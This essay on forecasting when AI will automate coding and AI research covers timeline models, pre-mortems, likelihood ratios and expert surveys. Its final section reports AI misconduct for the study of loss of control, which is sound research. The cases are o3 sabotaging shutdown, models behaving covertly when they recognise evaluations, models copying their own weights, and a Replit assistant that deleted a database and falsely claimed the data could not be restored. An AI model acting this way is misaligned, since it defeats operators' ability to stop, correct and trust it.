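The AI Futures Project originally forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and it still gives that method some weight. The method needs an estimate of the time horizon at which an AI could replace the engineers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years of human work to one, at 80 percent success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Mainly because of these changes and newer data, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

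By a rough calculation, lengthening the doubling time from four months to 5.5 delays the forecast date about three times as much as raising the required horizon from one working year to three. This is true even though the required horizon looks like the less certain assumption. A working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 12 doublings above the 27 minutes that Claude Opus 4.5 reached at 80 percent success. Those doublings take four years at four months each and five and a half years at 5.5 months each. Raising the required horizon to three years adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling.

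In that calculation, every doubling takes the same amount of time. The group expects later doublings to come faster, because it thinks AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, at which point the time horizon would become infinite. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total falls from four years to about two and a half. If each doubling takes 10 percent more, it rises to about seven.

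AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows how much this assumption affected Kokotajlo's forecast that December. Assuming a steady trend, with his other parameters unchanged, delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a steady trend and a doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should keep the other parameters unchanged, since a different trend would also change how he interpreted the time horizons. METR's simpler-model note reports a larger shift, from 2028 to 2049, from changing the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier.

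Measurement errors matter too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50 percent time horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. A 20 percent drop is only about a third of a doubling, but lowering the newest points more than the oldest also flattens the trend. If the horizon appears to double three times in a year and a correction then lowers only the last measurement by 20 percent, the doubling time rises from four months to about four and a half. Over 12 doublings, that adds nearly six months.

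**Coding uplift.** By August Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, as opposed to research as a whole. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the amount above 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. In their simple version of the model, the wait for an automated coder is

months = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)),

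where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and d is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That leads to May 2028.

The forecast date depends little on U. The full model gives U a median of 32, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months. The date depends much more on d, the time the gain takes to double. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, the automated coder arrives in November 2027, and if it doubles every ten months, the coder arrives in early 2030. The date also depends on today's uplift. Kokotajlo cites a METR study that found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives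 a date of May 2029, and starting from 1.04 gives about the end of April 2030.

The evidence for d comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would mean a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened it to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought the doubling was slower. Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimated doubling time would still be right if they always reported double the true gain, but it would be too short if they had become more enthusiastic over time.

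A reader of the August update objected that a speed-up for human engineers, however large, doesn't show that AI could work without them. The objection has some force, because a 20-fold uplift means that AI handles 95 percent of the work, by the same arithmetic as for RAND's 50 percent trigger. A company that fired its engineers at that point would have nobody to do the other 5 percent. Lifland and colleagues avoid this problem in the full model by letting the automated share follow a curve that levels off above 100 percent, so AI eventually masters every coding task. They argue that a curve levelling off at exactly 100 percent would leave people permanently better at something important. METR's simpler model uses a curve that levels off at exactly 100 percent, and its median for automating 99 percent of AI research is 2032.

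**No deliberate slowdown.** The forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The group made this explicit only in August. Its earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns caused by governments, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and some were assuming there would be none. A complete halt for a year would delay the automated coder by about a year. A planner who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out an automated coder by November 2027 can lower Kokotajlo's 50 percent to 35 percent (0.5 × 0.7).

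The five-year figure below comes from AI Futures Project's December 2025 version of the model. The other figures come from the simple calculations above, which leave out the full model's feedback between automation and progress.

| Assumption | Alternative | Change in the automated coder's date |
|---|---|---|
| Later time-horizon doublings come faster | All take equally long | 5 years later |
| The time horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | 18 months later |
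| An automated coder needs a one-year time horizon | Three years | 6 months later |
| Coding uplift is now 2 | 1.2 | 12 months later |
| The gain from uplift doubles every 5 months | Every 3.5 months | 6 months earlier |
| The gain from uplift doubles every 5 months | Every 10 months | 21 months later |
| An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20 | 32 | Under 4 months later |
| Nobody deliberately slows progress | A one-year halt | About 12 months later |

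The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is some reassurance about the inputs that differ between the methods, but none about those they share. All three use the same projections of computing power and human labour and leave out a deliberate slowdown, so an error in any of these would move the three dates together.

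The group noticed several of its assumptions only after they had affected a forecast. The model behind *AI 2027* assumed that software progress didn't get harder over time, and the forecasters hadn't realised this. Correcting it, along with lower estimates of how much early AI speeds up research, moved the forecast date about two years later. Until the summer of 2026, they also left out the time a company needs to retrain its models with better algorithms. Lifland still adds time to the model's output to allow for mistakes he hasn't found. A sensitivity table can't help with those, since it covers only the parameters someone thought to include.

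### How a pre-mortem works

The pre-mortem is a way to look for what the list has missed. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article as a tool for project teams. Collins, in *The premortem*, summarises his procedure:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
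4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

People write alone so that the first speaker doesn't set the topic for everyone else. Announcing the failure as a fact also makes it easier to point out weaknesses, because the leader has now asked for them. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem, but they had been reluctant to mention it.

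In a pre-mortem on a forecast, the leader announces that the predicted date was much too early or much too late. At the end, the group matches each reason given for the error to an assumption and asks what it could have observed beforehand.

### What the experiments measured

Klein claimed that people get 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome if they imagine that it has already happened. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and many guides to pre-mortems repeat the figure. Collins points out that the study doesn't support the word "correctly". Mitchell and her colleagues compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group produced about 30 percent more reasons, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

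The study doesn't show that a forecaster will foresee 30 percent more of what could go wrong, because the extra reasons people list may be wrong. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons why a forecast might fail, four of them sound. A 30 percent increase brings the list to 13. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, the team has found nothing new, and the share of sound reasons has dropped from 40 to 31 percent. The longer list may still be worth having, because the team can discard bad reasons later but can't examine a reason that nobody raised.

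Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full pre-mortem in 2010. They asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, and divided them among five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

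The researchers treated the fall in confidence as a success because they believed people are usually overconfident about their plans, which is often true. But nobody carried out the flu plan, so the study can't show whether the students' lower confidence was more accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time. Suppose a pre-mortem lowers her confidence in a plan from 80 to 65 percent. She is now better calibrated if such plans succeed 60 percent of the time, but worse calibrated if they succeed 90 percent of the time. An experiment that measured only her confidence would record the same drop in both cases.

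*Reasons for confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) did measure calibration, on a simpler task. People answered general-knowledge questions and estimated how likely their answers were to be right. Those who first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong gave more accurate probabilities, while those who wrote a supporting reason didn't. This supports the idea behind a pre-mortem. However, a forecaster of AI in 2030 may have no relevant knowledge to retrieve, whereas someone who doubts a quiz answer often does.

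Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 trial comes closest to testing whether pre-mortems help people find the correct reasons for failure. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious problems its managers had missed. Experts who didn't know which technique a team had used scored its risks for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored highly on both, and were better at identifying the problems that had actually occurred.

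This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from about 20 teams working on one engineering problem. Torpedo engineers also know a lot about how torpedoes fail, whereas AI forecasters have never seen an automated coder arrive and so have less experience to draw on when they imagine failures. The trials give a forecaster a reason to use a pre-mortem to find candidate assumptions, but they don't justify lowering her probability by however much the exercise lowers her confidence.

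### Two pre-mortems for one forecast

If a government office wants rules for automated AI research in force by Halstead's median of January 2029, it should run the exercise in both directions, asking what happens if that date proves too late and what happens if it proves too early. thezvi similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast scenario allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

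**The forecast was far too slow.** It is July 2027. A leading AI company has an automated coder, and the office's rules are still a draft. The staff write down what happened.

One official blames the office's reliance on released models, when the company had been using better ones internally for months. METR's study of Anthropic makes this explanation plausible. As thezvi describes it, the unreleased models made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. An observer who saw only the public models could still argue this. The study found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

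Another official writes that the office watched coding and ignored research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. The group doesn't use research taste to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. If AI companies can automate research taste sooner than expected, full coding ability may also arrive sooner.

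A third suspects the spending figures were wrong. The model's projections of computing power dated from December 2025, and by August Halstead expected AI companies to invest more than those projections implied.

**The forecast was far too fast.** It is January 2035. AI companies still employ thousands of software engineers, and Parliament wants to know why the office spent years on rules for something that hasn't happened.

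The first explanation is that the benchmarks were misleading. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test tasks are tidier than real work because a machine has to be able to mark the answers. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. The time horizon at 80 percent success on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic hadn't published comparable detail, but METR's finding of faster progress concerned Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if progress differs between the companies, or if a model's benchmark scores can rise quickly without the model getting much better at messy work.

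Other officials suggest a different shortage. Lifland thinks a lack of good training data might slow progress. Halstead suspects that AI may become technically skilled faster than it becomes trustworthy, so engineers would have to keep checking its work. Kokotajlo pointed out in December 2025 that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and couldn't keep up that pace once it used most of their training compute. One official writes that governments stepped in.

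The office can now turn each reason into something to watch.

| Imagined failure | Reason | Candidate indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow | Unreleased models were far ahead | Gap between companies' internal and public models on a capabilities index |
| Too slow | Research taste improved with coding | Scores against human experts at choosing experiments |
| Too slow | Companies bought more computing power than expected | Actual spending compared with the model's projection |
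| Too slow | Doublings came faster and faster | Length of each successive time-horizon doubling |
| Too fast | Benchmarks overstated performance on real work | Success rate on companies' own internal tasks |
| Too fast | Engineers still had to check everything | Share of AI-written work that needs human correction |
| Too fast | Staff surveys exaggerated uplift | Repeated randomised trials of coding speed |
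| Too fast | Governments slowed development | Binding limits on training or computing power |

Some observations could move the forecast either way. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would take fourfold or greater growth in AI revenue in 2026 as evidence for an earlier date, and a doubling or less as evidence for a later one. A comment in the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested checking whether AI for coding looks likely to earn more than all software engineers combined. Companies and investors already track revenue closely, so the office could start watching it right away. But sales can also grow because a company lowers its prices or devotes more of its computers to customers, even if its models have barely improved.

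## Choosing indicators that can show an assumption is false

A pre-mortem can produce more candidate indicators than a forecaster has time to watch. The ones worth watching are those she is much more likely to see if her assumption is false than if it is true. Many obvious candidates fail this test. For example, engineers at AI companies would surely use AI every day if it had doubled the speed of AI research, but they would probably also do so if it had sped up research by only 20 percent.

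### How far one observation should move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster assumes, with 90 percent confidence, that AI speeds up AI research by less than a factor of two. She finds an indicator that has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the assumption is false and a 10 percent chance if it is true. The indicator is six times as likely to appear if the assumption is false, so its likelihood ratio is 6.

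Suppose 100 forecasters each hold an assumption and watch for an indicator that it is false. Ten hold a false assumption, and six of those ten see the indicator. The other 90 hold a true one, but nine of them see the indicator anyway. So 15 forecasters see it, and six of the 15 have a false assumption. Seeing the indicator therefore raises the chance that an assumption is false from 10 to 40 percent. Of the 85 who don't see it, four have a false assumption, so not seeing it lowers the chance to about 5 percent.

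Using odds is a faster way to get the same answer. The odds that the assumption is false start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 6 makes them 6 to 9, or a 40 percent probability. The assumption is still more likely true than false, which is a good reason for a trigger to require forecasters to review the assumption rather than abandon it immediately.

A second indicator of the same strength multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, and raises the chance that the assumption is false to 80 percent. This holds only if the two indicators are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the assumption was true, seeing one wouldn't change the chance of seeing the other. If the second indicator just repeats the first, such as a newspaper's account of the same METR measurement, the chance stays at 40 percent. Most pairs fall in between. Suppose that after seeing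 the first indicator, the forecaster would expect the second with probability 0.9 if the assumption is false and 0.6 if it is true. The second indicator then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance that the assumption is false rises to 50 percent.

A forecaster usually has to estimate these probabilities by judgement, and should take the most care over the smaller one. If the indicator has a 0.2 chance of appearing when the assumption is true, instead of 0.1, the ratio falls from 6 to 3, and seeing the indicator raises the chance that the assumption is false to only 25 percent, instead of 40 percent. Changing the other probability from 0.6 to 0.7 only raises the result from 40 to 44 percent.

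A forecaster needs an indicator that has a high likelihood ratio and is reasonably likely to appear. For example, an AI company might announce that it had dismissed all its researchers because its models had replaced them. Suppose this has a 2 percent chance of happening if the assumption is false and a 0.01 percent chance if it is true. The announcement would raise her probability that the assumption is false from 10 percent to about 96 percent, but she should expect to see it only about once in 480 cases.

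### Writing the response down in advance

Before checking an indicator, the forecaster can write down the probability she will assign in each case, such as 40 percent if the indicator appears by the end of June and 5 percent if it doesn't. These conditional forecasts make it harder for her to decide afterwards that the indicator never meant much.

She can do the same for the event she ultimately cares about. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous capability had a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years if the assumption held and a 60 percent chance if it failed. With a 10 percent chance of failure, her present forecast is 15 percent. If the indicator appears, the forecast becomes 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 30 percent. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to about 12 percent. (This treats the indicator as relevant only because it bears on the assumption.)

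Her conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to her present forecast, just as her forecasts for a true and a false assumption did. The indicator has a 15 percent chance of appearing, so the average is 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 4.7, or about 10 percent, which matches her present forecast. If the average were higher, she would already expect evidence she hasn't seen to make her more worried, so she should raise her forecast now.

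Forecasters can easily break this rule by planning only for bad news. Suppose a forecaster gives an indicator a 15 percent chance of appearing, and says she will go to 40 percent if it appears and otherwise stay at 10. Her forecasts then average 14.5 percent, not 10, so at least one of her numbers is wrong. If seeing the indicator would raise her forecast, not seeing it has to lower it, though usually only a little, because the absence of an unlikely indicator is weak evidence. If Israeli analysts had written down in the spring of 1973 what a quiet May would show about Sadat's intentions, they might have drawn less comfort from it in October.

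### Canaries from a map of capabilities

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes finding indicators for AI by looking for milestones that make many later advances possible. It calls these milestones canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that asked experts for dates, because such surveys can't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds.

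The method has three steps. Researchers first ask experts for milestones on the way to some major event, preferably in areas each expert knows well. For example, a machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. The experts then draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. Finally, they pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, along with bottlenecks that block progress toward something important.

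Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for human-level AI, starting from interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines described what machine learning couldn't yet do. They found three candidate canaries. One was the ability to form abstract, separable representations of what a system perceives, which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other abilities. The others were flexible memory and the ability to reason about things a system can't observe directly, such as another person's intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves and described it as far from definitive.

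The map gives only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing a milestone if the assumption is false. Suppose a planner assumes that human-level AI is at least ten years away. If flexible memory is a necessary step and her assumption is false, she will almost certainly see it within ten years. But she may also see it in that time if her assumption is true, because a system could acquire flexible memory and still need 20 more years of work. An early milestone with many arrows leading out of it is especially likely to appear in both cases.

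A necessary milestone is more useful before any system reaches it. If human-level AI can't arrive without flexible memory, the planner can rule out an arrival today while no system has that ability. This conclusion is only as reliable as the arrow on the map that marks flexible memory as necessary. Someone may find a way to build human-level AI without it, and Cremer and Whittlestone expect such maps to need revision as research continues.

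The map also helps planners avoid double counting. If better representations lead to better grammar, better mathematics and more flexible memory, a planner who sees all three improve shouldn't treat them as three independent warnings, because they may all have followed from one advance.

Cremer and Whittlestone recommend setting a low bar for counting milestones as canaries, or early warning signs, because they would rather waste some effort on monitoring than miss a major change. They acknowledge that a wrong map of the milestones could draw attention away from something more important, and that a good one could help researchers reach the dangerous capability sooner. They did not test whether canaries predict anything, and said that doing so would require trying the method and tracking its predictions.

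### Asking which answers would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative an indicator is. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate short-term forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a fall in the population to below 5,000) by 2100. They then named earlier events that would change that probability, and the researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions for yes and no.

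Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if that event happened. The averaging rule then gives their forecast if the event doesn't happen. The survey also used the rule to catch inconsistent answers. Someone who puts extinction at 1 percent can't consistently say that an event with a 20 percent chance would raise it to 10 percent, because 20 percent of 10 percent is already 2 percent.

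McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which combines the size of the change in belief with the chance of getting each answer. They express the score as a share of the most anyone could learn. On this scale, the invented indicator above, with its ratio of 6, would resolve about 19 percent of the uncertainty about the assumption. The best question in the study, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050, followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3 percent.

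The best question for 2030, which scored 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems would shut a substantial number of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year. On average, the superforecasters thought this would make extinction 13 times more likely, raising their average estimate from 0.25 percent to about 3 percent. The experts, who started near 17 percent, thought it would nearly double the risk.

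The method did better than watching questions that were already popular. Its questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Its questions for later decades were on average 11 times as informative, but there were so few forecasters that this difference could have been due to chance. The interviews produced more questions about actual harm and alignment (whether AI systems do what people intend), while the popular questions dealt more with how fast AI was advancing.

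The scores are fragile because only eight superforecasters supplied them, and one person's strong opinion raised the score of the best 2030 question. At least one respondent learned little or nothing from every question. The researchers also asked five colleagues who knew the experts well to predict which questions the experts would find informative, and the predictions were poor. The experts ranked a question about AI systems buying things autonomously second among the questions for 2030, though it was included in the final survey only as a random pick from the bottom half of the list.

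Another difficulty is that each of these forecasts is a person's claim about how she will react to an event she hasn't seen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Anyone can forecast ten of the questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

### An attempt to close a disagreement

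An indicator can also be valuable because it may settle an argument. The institute tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their view of the risk.

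At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12 percent for the sceptics and 20 percent for the concerned group. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had said.

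The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them, so a yes would alarm them. A no would reassure the concerned group, since years of progress would have passed without these capabilities appearing. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 percent.

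The averaging rule helps explain why the effect is so small. Suppose two people agree that the answer to a question has a 20 percent chance of being yes. Each person's conditional forecasts average to that person's original forecast, so the average gap between them stays the same unless one answer would reverse which of them has the higher forecast. The gap can be expected to narrow only if they also disagree about the chance of a yes. In an earlier tournament run by the same researchers, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. Questions about the next few years may come too early to separate the two groups.

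Other results fit this explanation. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the two groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, that AI would cause a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was about speed, although they also disagreed about how readily AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

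The groups also found different questions informative. For the concerned participants, these were mostly about alignment research, while for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had harmfully sought power. A planner who has to satisfy both concerned and sceptical colleagues will need indicators of both kinds.

Other adversarial collaborations don't routinely end in agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed described some change in belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

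Defining a question precisely can also weaken it. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the project online, a reader pointed out that one criterion was much harder than the others for a frontier model that runs on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. If a question can resolve yes only when a model meets the hardest criterion, a no is poor evidence that the model lacks the easier capabilities.

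### What AI researchers expect to see

People who build AI might be well placed to know which observations matter. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI, faster each time and eventually without human help.

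Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally carries out complete cycles of research alone. Four of them proposed tracking this with time horizons, from software tasks of an hour or two to research projects of 40 hours or more. The predictions diverge about what happens after AI systems become autonomous developers. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

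People on both sides of that dispute expect AI to get better at coding, so even an impressive improvement is only weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same improvement could be strong evidence against a different assumption, such as the view that AI will never do more than autocomplete code. A forecaster therefore has to calculate the ratio separately for each assumption.

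To test the claim about an explosion, she would need an indicator on which the two sides make different predictions. If each generation of AI shortens the time needed to develop the next, even when computing power grows no faster than before, that is evidence for an explosion over steady progress. If AI takes over more of the development work but the time between generations stays the same, that supports the sceptics.

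The interviews also give forecasters a reason to be cautious about using product releases as an indicator. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. A year with few releases could then mean either that progress had stalled or that a company was using its best model privately.

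These counts may not represent the profession as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had written about self-improving AI or came through personal recommendations. For some of the results, Field and colleagues also used Claude to categorize the transcripts.

### Matching indicators to disputes

RAND's study of AGI forecasting separates three disputes that people often conflate: whether current methods will keep improving or need a new architecture (capability), how fast the economy and society will change once the technology exists (diffusion), and how suddenly capabilities will grow (takeoff).

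Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several imperfect indicators together, which they consider more important than finding a single definitive one. They want frequent readings because annual ones would come too slowly if major advances arrive in the late 2020s. Their indicators include time horizons, scores on private benchmarks, researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them, and changes in jobs and productivity. The table groups these indicators by dispute and gives one way each could appear even if the assumption is true.

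| Dispute | Assumption at risk | Indicator | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Current methods will soon stall | Longer time horizons, higher scores on private benchmarks | Test tasks are tidier than real work |
| Diffusion | The economy will adjust slowly | Job losses and productivity gains in exposed occupations | A recession, or firms correcting earlier overhiring |
| Takeoff | AI speeds up research by less than a factor of two | Researchers report much more help from AI | Staff overestimate how much time they save |

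A forecaster can sometimes test an alternative explanation separately. If she suspects that a recession caused job losses, she can check whether occupations that AI barely affects have also lost jobs. If they haven't, a recession becomes a less likely explanation, and the losses become stronger evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

Time horizons and scores on private benchmarks may both rise because a company has trained its models on more tasks like those in the tests. A survey of the company's staff is subject to different errors, so combining it with either measure provides more information than combining the two measures with each other.

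### Warning signs for loss of control

A company or government that relies on AI systems usually assumes it can stop them and undo what they have done. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out a framework for noticing when this assumption no longer holds. They wrote it at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, after four closed discussions with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts. The paper defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

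The framework draws on indications and warning, a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Its users first list behaviours to watch for, then look for documented cases of each. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven. The last two columns of the table show the likelihood-ratio test for each behaviour, added here because the framework does not estimate how often each would occur if control were secure.

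| Indicator | What it covers | How it can appear while control is secure | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing other goals covertly while appearing aligned | A model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Monitors repeatedly miss the hidden behaviour in real use |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing operators | Training on user approval rewards flattery | A misled operator grants access or skips a check |
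| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Training rewards confident guesses | False reports prevent operators from stepping in |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | A model puts its task ahead of a vague shutdown instruction | Shutdown fails and so does the backup |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond its limits | Safeguards block the attempt | Operators can't find or revoke the access |
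| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Training examples left the goal ambiguous | The wrong goal survives every attempt to correct it |
| Model and behaviour drift | Losing alignment gradually during use | The developer updates the model | Nobody at the company made the change or can undo it |

The clearest example of a weak indicator is goal misgeneralisation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent was trained to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned the wrong goal, but the researchers could still easily switch the game off. Their other example is insecure code, which a study found in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. This is a problem for software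 security, but it would occur whether or not operators could control the model that wrote the code.

The evidence for self-preservation is harder to dismiss. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would allow a shutdown in the middle of a task. In its initial trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Some models sabotaged it even when told to allow the shutdown. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. The reduction suggests that confusion about priorities explained part of the behavior. The models ran in a sealed-off test environment, so the experimenters remained in control throughout.

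The 79 acts of sabotage in these 100 trials come close to refuting the assumption that AI systems don't resist their operators, at least for that model in that setting. They are much weaker evidence against the assumption that operators can still stop a system that resists, because a contained experiment doesn't test the full set of safeguards. The framework puts both assumptions under the heading of control. A planner who separated them could take the experiments seriously without concluding that control has already failed.

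Scheming also weakens the evidence from other indicators. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model misbehaves covertly, and a test would catch such a model 60 percent of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If the model often recognises the test, so that it would be caught only 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to only about 8 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring after release as well as tests beforehand.

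They say that all seven indicators have already appeared, and they describe 11 groups of cases, mostly from experiments. They don't label any of the 11 as unauthorised resource acquisition, although AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems later in 2026. Some of the cases could still fit that label. In one staged test, for example, models that expected to be replaced sometimes copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

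The framework then turns the cases into a warning level.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several real incidents, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
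| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective and harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and one of their own cases shows how hard it would be to agree on one. In 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which would put it at level 2. But they also count it as deception, self-preservation and scheming, and it involved concealment and measurable harm, all of which are conditions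 for level 4. The scheme doesn't specify how many of a level's conditions must be met, so two careful analysts could report different levels from the same facts.

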